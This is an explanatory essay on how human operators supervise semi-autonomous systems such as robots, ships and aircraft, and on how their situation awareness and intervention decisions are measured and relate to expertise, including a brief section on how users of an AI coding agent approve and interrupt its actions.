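# Operator training and proficiency in the human supervision of semi-autonomous systems

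## What does a supervisor of a semi-autonomous system do, and what is there to be good at?

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that runs itself most of the time and needs a person only occasionally. Examples include airliners on autopilot, chemical plants, survey drones, driverless cars and software agents. The person who watches the system and can step in is its supervisor, or operator, and anything the supervisor does to override, redirect or stop it is an intervention. An excellent supervisor can go most of an hour without visibly doing anything. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have asked for more than forty years what supervisors have to know, how much training and experience help, and which parts of the job people do badly.

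### A robot in a tunnel

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied a small-scale version of the job in the laboratory. Each of 27 participants supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored unmapped tunnels on its own. The goal was to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit. The screen showed a 3D map that grew as the robot moved, its planned route, video from its camera, the state of the network connection and any errors. If the robot got into difficulty, the participant could place a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to, but only one per tunnel.

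In one of the four tunnels, the robot passes through an intersection, meets some obstacles and gets stuck in a narrow passage. Until the robot stops moving, the supervisor only monitors, glancing between map and video. The robot sometimes frees itself after a stop, so the supervisor has to judge whether it will do so this time. One participant gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". The researchers used a similar threshold, counting an intervention as due once the robot had spent 10 seconds stuck at the place where they had designed it to fail.

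The supervisor then places a waypoint. Its position and direction both matter, and some participants pointed the robot straight into the narrow passage. After handing back control, the supervisor returns to watching as the robot drives to the waypoint and resumes exploring. Jiang and colleagues' participants never saw this last part because the simulation ended when they placed the waypoint. The researchers ran it forward later to see how much more tunnel the robot covered.

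That forward run showed Jiang and colleagues what the robot did when left alone, which a working supervisor rarely gets to see. One experienced participant intervened and afterwards suspected that the robot would have recovered without help. In the field, nobody could have checked, because the intervention would have prevented them from seeing what the robot did on its own. Human help generally improved coverage in three of the tunnels, but in the remaining one the robot did better without it.

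A single click is a small part of the real work. The simulator's maps came from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised a team of underground robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) includes a timeline of one team's 60-minute final run. The supervisor drove robots by hand only for four launches and five interventions, and spent the rest of the hour watching live video from two robots, reviewing the robots' reports of objects they had detected, and passing finds on to the organisers. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues asked operators about 16 real search-and-rescue missions. The operators said they stepped in to get robots to priority areas faster or to get them past difficult ground and dead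 ends, and were comfortable leaving the robots alone when things were going well.

### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan calls this kind of work supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare the supervisor to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Under their strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing, acting, sensing the result and correcting, without waiting for anyone. A looser definition also includes computers that only translate a person's commands into detailed actions or condense data for display. The tunnel robot meets the strict definition, as does their simpler example of a lift operator who presses "door open"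 for an approaching passenger while the doors are closing by themselves.

Sheridan and Hennessy break the work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened so as to plan better. In a later list, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan made diagnosing a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This is sensible because, in the tunnel, the operator can see at a glance that the robot has stopped but needs to know why before setting a useful waypoint.

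Jiang and colleagues' participants did no planning, so their study leaves out a good deal of what a supervisor does. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) point out in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* that how much a supervisor has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the plan and instructions were. A supervisor who keeps the robot out of narrow passages from the start will intervene less often, and a count of interventions would not measure that skill.

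### Three levels of awareness

To monitor well, a supervisor needs what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) describes three levels of it. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts, for example that the robot has not moved for eight seconds and the camera shows a wall. Level 2 is understanding what those facts mean for the goal, in this case that the robot is wedged in rather than pausing before a turn. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, for example that the robot will not get free, and that if it does, it will drive into the same gap again.

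An operator can achieve Level 1 without the higher levels. In the tunnel where the robot did better alone, nothing went visibly wrong until late in the mission, when the robot reached an intersection and took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Level 1 was easy because the robot kept moving and the map showed where it had been, but only a few participants recognised the mistake and corrected it.

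Most recorded failures are nonetheless failures of perception, the simpler kind. Endsley and Rodgers report an analysis of 33 incidents involving air traffic controllers, of which 69% were failures of perception, 19% of comprehension and 12% of projection. The most common problem was that the controller had not looked at available information. Among airline accidents that involved both pilot error and poor awareness, the shares were 72%, 22% and 6%. These shares are rough. The controller incidents came from voluntary reports, which often leave out why an error happened, and an overlooked aircraft is probably easier to identify in a written account than a faulty projection.

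### Why watching differs from doing

Someone who can drive a robot may not be able to supervise it when it drives itself. The classic argument for this is in the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical and power plants. Bainbridge argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they know how to automate. The operator is left with a more or less arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest one, taking over when the automation cannot cope.

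Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator may have become a beginner again after a long period of monitoring. A takeover also usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average.

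Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which operators develop by using that knowledge and seeing the results, something a monitor seldom does. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The second is an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build this picture, but a monitor who has to act within seconds does not have that time.

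Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions beyond judging whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, because the job itself provides so little practice.

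Bainbridge argued all this without running an experiment. Some of the argument also applies more to a quiet control room than to a robot that gets stuck every few minutes because, as Bainbridge allows, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. But researchers can test the central prediction in a laboratory, which is that people will be worse at taking over a system if they have been watching it than if they have been operating it. They call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In slides from 2000, Endsley's firm SA Technologies divided the problem into trouble detecting that the system has failed and trouble working out its state.

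Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed and people had to continue without it. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered lost skill, lapses of vigilance and changes in feedback, among other explanations, but concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who only watch do less with the same information. A laboratory session is also too short for much skill to fade, so the result supports Bainbridge on the running picture but leaves open whether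 manual skills fade.

In a follow-up with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) split a control task between person and computer in various ways. Having the computer carry out the actions helped most while the automation worked but hurt recovery when it failed. According to lecture slides from NASA, more automation in general brings bigger benefits when it works and bigger problems when it doesn't, though the problems are smaller when the operator can see the system's workings.

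Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, however, review studies in which adaptive cruise control improved drivers' awareness under normal conditions, presumably by freeing attention. One explanation they cite is that automation reduces awareness only when it replaces a task that required attention. Steering is so automatic for a practised driver that handing it over reduces awareness very little. If that is right, "watching is worse than doing" is too general, because the loss of awareness depends on which part of the job the machine takes.

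### Three kinds of competence

So what is there to be good at? At least three things, which overlap but can fail separately.

Part of a supervisor's skill is knowing the task. The tunnel supervisor has to know that only new ground counts, and what a steep slope or a dead end means for a search. A mine rescuer who has never seen a robot would already know much of this. The participants who failed to notice the wrong turn at the intersection needed this kind of knowledge, and Bainbridge had it in mind when observing that a monitor must know what correct behaviour looks like before noticing a departure from it.

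A supervisor also needs to know how the particular system behaves and fails. This robot jams in narrow passages, hesitates at intersections and sometimes gets free unaided. Somebody who sends it into a tight gap may understand tunnels well but not know the robot. This knowledge transfers poorly, since a different robot, or the same one after a software update, may fail in other situations. It also determines how far the supervisor should trust the machine, and people can trust a machine too little or too much. Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, but they also cite an experiment in which relative novices handed a task to a computer although the evidence in front of them showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

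The last is the skill of monitoring and timing interventions, which includes judging where to look, how often, how long to wait, and when to return control to the robot. A supervisor can know exactly which passages trap a robot and still miss it entering one because they are watching another robot's video. The participant who waited 10 to 20 seconds used system knowledge to recognize that the robot often recovers in that time, and timing skill to hold off that long while the mission clock ran.

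### Same hours, different supervisors

Employers and researchers often describe a supervisor by hours of experience. Suppose Hanna and Luis have each logged 200 hours supervising the same tunnel robot.

Luis had more training, meaning instruction and practice that somebody arranged for him. He spent two days in a simulator while an instructor staged jams and lost connections, whereas Hanna watched a video, placed some practice waypoints and passed a quiz. Hanna had more experience, meaning that more happened to her on the job. She worked in a mine full of rubble and stepped in several times a shift, whereas Luis worked in smooth concrete tunnels and stepped in four times in all. If Bainbridge is right that working knowledge comes from use and feedback, Hanna learned far more from her 200 hours than Luis did from his.

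Ability is what each operator brought to the job. Linkov and Vanžura's review links awareness to working memory, spatial ability and the capacity to divide attention, and they suggest that people who play a lot of 3D computer games may make better remote drivers. Suppose Luis has more ability than Hanna. He also has more recent practice, since he worked yesterday and Hanna last supervised the robot ten months ago.

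Proficiency is how well each of them can do the job today, and the details above don't show that. Hanna may still recognise a jam sooner than Luis, or she may no longer be as good at judging how long to wait. Luis may use the screen quickly but not know what a real jam looks like. To find out, someone would have to give both of them the same runs, including some where the robot stays stuck and some where it recovers on its own, and score what they do.

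Researchers blur these distinctions, as employers do. Jiang and colleagues sorted participants into novice, intermediate and experienced groups after the sessions, based on the participants' own reports of their background. The experienced group had five people, who had used the simulator for between one and five years, some daily and some about once a month.

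## How are a supervisor's awareness and performance measured?

A researcher can compare Hanna and Luis on the same runs by scoring what they know about the robot or what they do in response. Most human factors instruments score knowledge. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, most with little evidence behind them. The tools include quizzes, self-ratings, observer ratings and measures of bodily signals such as eye movements.

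### Freezing the simulation

The best-supported tool for measuring awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers pause a simulation at a moment the supervisor can't predict, blank the screens, and ask what was happening. They then check the answers against the state of the simulation. The questions cover all three levels of awareness. For example, someone supervising a robot in a tunnel might be asked whether it was moving, why it had stopped, and whether it would get free without help.

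Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describe the usual method for choosing questions to test an operator's awareness, goal-directed task analysis. Researchers interview experts about the operator's goals, the decisions behind each goal and the information each decision requires. This takes a lot of work, and a new system or role needs new questions.

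Moens and colleagues also collected the published rules for running the quiz. Supervisors get three to five practice trials. The first freeze comes no sooner than three minutes into a run, and at least one or two more follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze lasts at most two minutes and includes roughly 10 to 15 questions.

Under the rules, researchers should also score the three levels separately, but many don't. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), people supervising ground robots answered one question per level about each robot, five times per trial, and got a point for every correct answer, up to 30. Someone who perceived and understood everything but predicted nothing would score 20, the same as someone who was fairly good at all three.

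Adding up scores across levels of situation awareness can hide effects that run in opposite directions. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) had 12 air traffic control instructors handle simulated traffic and answer freeze questions about the present and the future. One performance measure was the number of control actions left at the end, with fewer being better. Controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. Durso and colleagues suspected that the latter group was attending to the present at the expense of the future. The evidence is thin, because each controller got only three two-choice questions of each type, and a person guessing at random would get at least two right half the time.

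Most of the evidence for SAGAT comes from Endsley's own reviews. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected an expected difference, such as one between two display designs, about 85% of the time, and this rose to 94% in the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. Moens and colleagues call SAGAT the current gold standard, although they acknowledge that it's awkward for the case for a test to come from its inventor. They also suspect that the questions in published studies are better than the ones people write in practice.

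A question can also tip the supervisor off about what to watch next, although none of the 11 studies that checked found that freezes hurt performance. The quiz relies on memory, and a good supervisor doesn't memorise everything. Durso and colleagues point out that a controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign if they know where on the screen to find it. Freezing only works in a simulator, and Linkov and Vanžura doubt that researchers could use it with remote drivers in real traffic. Green and colleagues suggest that military testers add short simulator sessions to their field trials.

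### Asking while the task runs

Durso's group developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, that leaves the task running and the displays on. In the air traffic study, a phone rang at the controller's desk. The controller picked up when ready, and an experimenter read out a question and started a timer. Because controllers could look up the answers, nearly all of them got the questions about the present right. The main score was therefore speed. A controller who already knew the answer, or knew exactly where to look, would answer quickly. On average, controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and about 4 more to answer the question.

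A slow answer to a SPAM question might mean that the controller is confused or only that they are busy, and SPAM scores do correlate with workload. People can also put off the question until they are less busy, so the method samples too few of the moments when a supervisor is most likely to lose track of the situation. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. It isn't clearly less disruptive than freezing the task, since 6 of the 15 studies that tested for disruption found that it hurt performance or added workload. Its main advantage is that researchers can use it when they can't stop the task.

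### Asking supervisors to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is much cheaper. After a run, supervisors rate the situation and themselves on ten scales, which *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sorts into three groups. Demand (D) covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply (S) covers how alert the supervisor was, how well they concentrated and divided their attention, and how much capacity they had to spare. Understanding (U) covers the amount and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The score is:

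SART = U − (D − S)

Suppose Hanna gives one rating out of 7 for each group. In a quiet tunnel she rates her understanding at 5, demand at 2 and supply at 6, so her score is 5 − (2 − 6) = 9. In a busier tunnel she again rates her understanding at 5, but she rates demand at 6 and supply at 4, so her score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. Her score drops by six points even though she rated her understanding the same in both tunnels.

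The standard criticism of SART is that it partly measures workload. Two of its three terms come close to describing mental workload, and Moens and colleagues report that its scores correlate with those of NASA-TLX, a widely used workload questionnaire. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people helped automated vehicles from a remote workstation while doing a second task of varying difficulty. Their SART scores fell sharply as the second task got harder, but hardly differed between driving scenarios. The researchers concluded that awareness had got worse. It may have, since *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose for operators of unmanned vehicles. But the added workload would probably have lowered SART scores even if awareness hadn't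 changed.

A better check of SART is to compare its scores with how much people know about the situation. Most studies find no significant correlation between SART and quiz scores, though some find a moderate one. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people answered questions about the situation and said how sure they were. Those with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate.

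*Will You Be Aware?* (2025) reports a slightly more favourable result. Researchers labelled the awareness of 30 augmented-reality users as good or poor in two incidents each, and the labels correlated with SART scores at 0.26. Under a different labelling rule, the correlation was 0.15 and not significant. The researchers preferred the first rule partly because its labels agreed better with SART, so 0.26 seems likely to overstate the relationship.

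People also rate their awareness after they know how the run went, so a supervisor who got lucky may remember having understood everything. SART is still useful as a measure of confidence, because a supervisor who is wrong but certain has no reason to look again, as one with doubts would. Researchers can tell whether that confidence is justified only by comparing the rating with quiz answers or with what the supervisor did.

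### Tracking the eyes

An eye tracker records where someone is looking, many times a second, without asking them anything. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021) describes the main measures. Fixations are pauses of roughly 180 to 300 milliseconds in which the eye takes in information. Saccades are the jumps between fixations, lasting 10 to 100 milliseconds, when the eye takes in almost nothing. Trackers also record pupil size and blinking. The researcher marks areas of interest on the screen, such as the robot's map, its video and its error messages, then counts the fixations on each area and adds up how long they last.

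Where a supervisor looks is good evidence about Level 1. If Luis never looked at the error panel, he didn't read the error. Martinez-Marquez and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers who fixated more often on the relevant areas detected more failures. But if Luis looks at a stuck robot for five seconds, he could be working out how to free it, or he could have no idea what is wrong. Long fixations have been associated with distraction in drivers and with a sharper sense of risk in construction workers.

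Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation on any eye measure. Pupil size is even harder to interpret because it also changes with light, emotion, fatigue and workload. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) of 26 simulator studies found that gaze was a fairly good guide to performance when the simulator made people process information as they would in the real job, with an average correlation of about 0.48. The average was 0.18 in simulators that did this only moderately well.

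### Does awareness predict performance?

Researchers often use awareness scores to judge a display or a training course, assuming that people who are more aware will also perform better. Bakdash (2021) led the broadest test of that assumption, a meta-analysis of 678 correlations between awareness and performance. The correlations came from 77 papers and covered ten ways of measuring awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, but individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings higher awareness might go with slightly worse performance.

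A correlation of 0.26 is small for practical purposes. If both scores follow bell curves and you pick two supervisors at random, the one with the higher awareness score will also perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Endsley had earlier reported much higher average correlations between awareness and performance, about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) traced the difference to Endsley's decision to average only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Endsley's reason was that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. But the typical study had 24 participants, and in a sample that small a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be even nearly significant, so averaging only those that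 pass is bound to give a fairly high figure. When Bakdash and colleagues included all the correlations reported in the same papers, the average fell to 0.29.

Endsley reasonably argues that knowing about one robot shouldn't help anyone supervise another. But researchers need to decide which kinds of awareness are relevant before they see the results, and Endsley decided afterwards, based on the results. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned non-significant results without giving numbers or left out results they must have had. These problems don't make awareness irrelevant. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

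One reason the link between awareness and performance isn't stronger is that awareness only improves the odds of performing well. A supervisor can understand exactly why a robot is stuck and still place a bad waypoint, or miss the problem without consequence because the robot frees itself. Another reason is that performance is hard to measure. Durso and colleagues also had an expert watch the controllers and mark what they did badly on a standard form. Across four scenarios, the correlation between the expert's marks and the number of outstanding actions ranged from −0.47 to 0.14. If two reasonable measures of performance disagree that much, no awareness score could predict both well.

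So an awareness score can't replace a performance score, but it can help explain one. If Luis leaves a robot stuck, a quiz can help show whether he didn't see it, didn't understand that it was stuck, or expected it to recover. Each calls for different training.

### Intervening as a detection problem

The most direct way to score a supervisor's actions is to create problems and observe the response. Durso and colleagues planted errors in two of their scenarios, such as a pilot reading an instruction back wrongly, and timed how long the controllers took to correct them. Green and colleagues like such measures because they don't interrupt the work, but warn that testers must decide in advance which behaviour matters and then show that it does.

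Average reaction times can also mislead because they leave out errors the controller never caught. A controller who catches one error in 3 seconds and misses three others will look faster than one who takes 8 seconds to catch each of the four. Faster reactions aren't always better, either. A supervisor who steps in after 2 seconds will never leave a robot stuck for long, but will also help many robots that were about to free themselves.

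A fair score has to include the times when the supervisor was right not to intervene. Sensitivity is the share of needed interventions that the supervisor made, and specificity is the share of unneeded ones that they avoided. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, because a supervisor who always intervenes has a sensitivity of 1, the maximum, and one who never intervenes has a specificity of 1.

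Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for many kinds of yes-or-no judgement, separates the supervisor's ability to tell the two situations apart from their general willingness to act. Imagine that every situation gives the supervisor some feeling of trouble, which is usually stronger when the robot does need help. The feelings form two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of situation, and the supervisor intervenes whenever the feeling passes a certain threshold. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold is the response bias, c. With H for the sensitivity and F for the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity:

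d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the supervisor can't tell the situations apart. A negative c means they lean towards intervening, and a positive c means they lean towards waiting.

Suppose Hanna makes 84% of the needed interventions and avoids 84% of the unneeded ones. Her d′ is 2 and her c is 0. Luis makes 93% of the needed interventions but avoids only 69% of the unneeded ones. His d′ is also 2, but his c is −0.5. He recognises trouble as well as Hanna does but acts on weaker evidence. Teaching him more about jams wouldn't fix that, though asking him to wait a little longer might. Whether it needs fixing depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If a missed jam loses a robot and a needless waypoint wastes ten seconds, Luis may have the better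 policy.

### Seven officers and eight encounters

A 2024 experiment in a Norwegian ship simulator shows how a supervisor's awareness and performance can be measured in practice, and how limited the data can be. Seven deck officers each supervised the same eight encounters with other ships, which were based on real traffic in a fjord and presented in random order. In each encounter, a notification called the officer to the bridge, where a chart showed the ship's original route and its planned manoeuvre. The officer then had one to two minutes to allow the manoeuvre or take over.

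The researchers created the manoeuvres and deliberately made some of them dangerous or second-rate. Independent experts decided which encounters required an intervention, and the method called for dropping any encounter they disagreed about.

The researchers reported that, over all 56 runs, there were as many correct interventions as correct decisions to leave the ship alone, and as many unneeded interventions as missed ones. That implies an intervention was needed in 28 of the runs. Since everyone saw the same eight encounters, four of them needed an intervention.

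Candidate 1 intervened in seven of the eight encounters, including all four that needed it. Candidate 4 intervened in only two, so their sensitivity can't be higher than 0.5. Candidate 4's exact scores depend on which two those were, and the table shows the possibilities. The d′ and c values include a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of interventions and 1 to each number of encounters, because z has no finite value at a rate of 0 or 1.

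| | Needed interventions made | Unneeded interventions made | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Candidate 4, if both were needed | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Candidate 4, if one was needed | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Candidate 4, if neither was needed | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 0.64 |

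Whichever row is right, candidate 1 leans heavily towards taking over and candidate 4 towards waiting. Their d′ also differs in every row, but which officer is better at telling good manoeuvres from bad ones depends on which row is right. The accuracy scores alone would not show the difference in willingness to intervene. In the most favourable case for candidate 4, accuracy is 0.625 against 0.75, a gap of one encounter, although one officer took over almost every time and the other almost never did.

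Eight encounters are also far too few to estimate sensitivity or specificity precisely. An officer who makes only 60% of needed interventions in the long run would still make four out of four about 13% of the time. Candidate 1's 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 1 for sensitivity and from about 0.01 to 0.81 for specificity. To estimate a sensitivity of around 0.8 to within 0.1 either way, a test would need about 60 encounters that call for an intervention. It would need a similar number that don't to estimate specificity equally well.

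The choice of encounters also affects measured performance, and separating its effect from that of the officers takes a statistical model. In one encounter, all seven officers intervened and were right to. In another, five of the seven took over when the experts saw no need. An unneeded intervention isn't always a misjudgement. Several officers explained afterwards that they had agreed with the manoeuvre and just wanted it done sooner.

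### Why hours and self-ratings are weak substitutes

Testing people this way is expensive, so employers are tempted to ask supervisors how well they understand the system, or to count their hours.

After the runs in the ship study, the officers rated how well they had understood the reasoning behind the proposed manoeuvres. The ratings had no clear relationship with accuracy, though seven officers are too few to rule out a modest one. The interviews gave clearer evidence that self-assessments can be wrong. Two of the unneeded interventions brought the ship uncomfortably close to another vessel, but the officers responsible hadn't noticed and thought that both their awareness and their actions had been adequate. Supervisors can't rate their awareness accurately unless they know what they missed, and if they had known, they would have done something about it. Self-ratings are especially problematic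 for novices, who may be overconfident because they don't yet know what can go wrong.

Hours are at least objective, but they measure only exposure. The 12 instructors in Durso's study had an average of 18.8 years in air traffic control, yet working alone they caught an average of half the planted errors, so long experience doesn't guarantee that a controller will notice one. Individual scores ranged from 25% to 75%, which is weak evidence that equally seasoned controllers differ widely in skill. Each score rests on four errors, so 12 people with identical skill could easily produce the same range by luck. The same people also didn't stand out in the other planted-error scenario, where they worked with an assistant.

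Hours of experience are probably an even worse guide to proficiency for supervisors of semi-autonomous systems than for controllers, who make decisions all day. Luis intervened four times in 200 hours, which provides about as much evidence of his sensitivity as the ship researchers had for each officer. His log also omits every occasion when the robot needed help and he didn't notice.

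## How do experienced supervisors differ from new ones, and is experience the cause?

Hours are a weak guide to an individual supervisor's skill, but experienced supervisors could still be better on average. Jiang and colleagues designed their tunnel study to test this. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University, and sorted them into three groups. The 11 novices had little or no background in AI, robotics or similar simulations. The 11 intermediates knew some robotics or AI but had never used this simulator. The five experienced participants had a lot of experience with the simulator or in the field. Everyone supervised the robot in all four tunnels. The researchers had recorded its movements in advance, so everyone watched the same events until they placed their one waypoint.

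### When supervisors step in

Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, who tended to wait until closer to the planned failure. Surprisingly, the novices' timing also varied less from person to person. Jiang and colleagues think this is because novices relied on a few obvious cues, such as the robot stopping, getting close to a wall or returning to areas it had already covered. People who knew more about robots gave it more time to recover on its own.

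These differences were statistically significant, but the test treated each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Differences between tunnels explained about four times as much of the variation in timing as the supervisor's experience did.

In signal detection terms, novices may step in early for two reasons. They may be worse at telling a stuck robot from a hesitating one (a lower d′), or they may distinguish the two equally well but act on weaker evidence (a lower c). Four decisions per person are too few to separate these explanations. Novices in the study also had little chance to learn better timing, because each run ended with the waypoint and nobody saw what happened next. After one tunnel, a novice concluded that they should have acted sooner, and in another they stepped in as soon as the robot's trouble continued.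 This novice seems to have moved further from what the experienced participants did.

Users of AI coding agents seem to change in the opposite direction, intervening more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its agent for writing and running code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, and could interrupt the agent while it worked. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the agent's work from a user's message until it stops) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

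Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users resemble the experienced tunnel supervisors, who also let the machine carry on for longer. Their higher interruption rate doesn't contradict the tunnel result, because Jiang and colleagues measured when people made a single intervention, while Anthropic measured how often people intervened.

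More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Anthropic didn't score whether each interruption was necessary, so its data can't be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Users also interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff gained experience during those months, but the agent also improved.

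Users who stop approving each step may also give up less oversight than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, but users who approve that many may have stopped reading the prompts. The 20% and 40% figures predate Anthropic's decision to make automatic operation the default on most plans, so they describe people who had to choose to stop approving actions one by one.

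### Whether stepping in helps

In Jiang and colleagues' forward runs, the robot covered significantly more ground after intermediate or experienced participants intervened than it did alone or after novices intervened. The novices' interventions were not significantly better than leaving the robot alone, and some reduced the area it covered. In the third tunnel, where the robot took a wrong turn without getting stuck, it did better unaided.

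Waypoint quality explains part of the difference. Participants at every level usually placed waypoints close to the robot, but experienced participants pointed it away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often aimed it the wrong way, for example into the narrow passage where it would get stuck.

Another part may come from the study's rules, which allowed only one waypoint. A novice who used it early had none left when the robot reached the planned failure, and in the forward run nobody could help the robot again. A working supervisor could place a second waypoint. The study therefore probably makes early intervention look worse than it would be on the job, at least when intervening takes one click.

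The intermediates' interventions were better than the novices', and the difference between the intermediates and the experienced group was only borderline. The intermediates had never used the simulator, so practice with this particular robot can't explain their advantage over the novices. General knowledge of how robots navigate is a plausible explanation, although people who choose to study robotics may differ from others in many ways. The tunnel again mattered much more than the supervisor, explaining about 13 times as much of the variation in area covered as the difference between groups did.

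### Noticing a quiet fault

Chan, Pazouki and Norman, in *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers*, tested 50 navigators on faults that are harder to notice than a robot that stops moving. The 36 cadets and 14 qualified officers kept watch in a ship simulator and did some routine paperwork while the autopilot steered. In one 20-minute exercise, the rudder slipped 7.5 degrees to starboard and the turn indicator froze, but the radar showed the ship turning. In another, the gyrocompass drifted by 3 degrees a minute and the ship turned with it, while the heading display still showed the correct course. Navigators could detect this from the clicking of the magnetic compass, the positions of other ships or the backup gyrocompass. In both exercises, an alarm sounded once the ship was 20 degrees off course.

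About 90% of the navigators reacted to the rudder fault, 52% before the alarm. Only 30% reacted to the compass drift, 16% before the alarm. Most of the navigators did nothing about the drift even after the alarm had signalled that the ship was off course, perhaps because the main display still showed it on course.

Experience clearly helped people catch the easier fault. All 14 officers caught it, and four of the five people who missed it were cadets in the first phase of their training. By Chan and colleagues' percentages, seven of the 14 officers caught the compass drift, compared with eight of the 36 cadets. The other seven officers let the ship wander off course. If rank made no difference, a gap between officers and cadets at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so rank probably helps, but the evidence isn't strong.

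Chan and colleagues concluded that skill varied a lot among officers of the same rank. The cadets also varied, and those in the final phase of training had both the fastest reaction to the rudder fault (60 seconds) and the slowest successful one (506 seconds). Employers who assign watches by rank would treat the two cadets with those times as equivalent.

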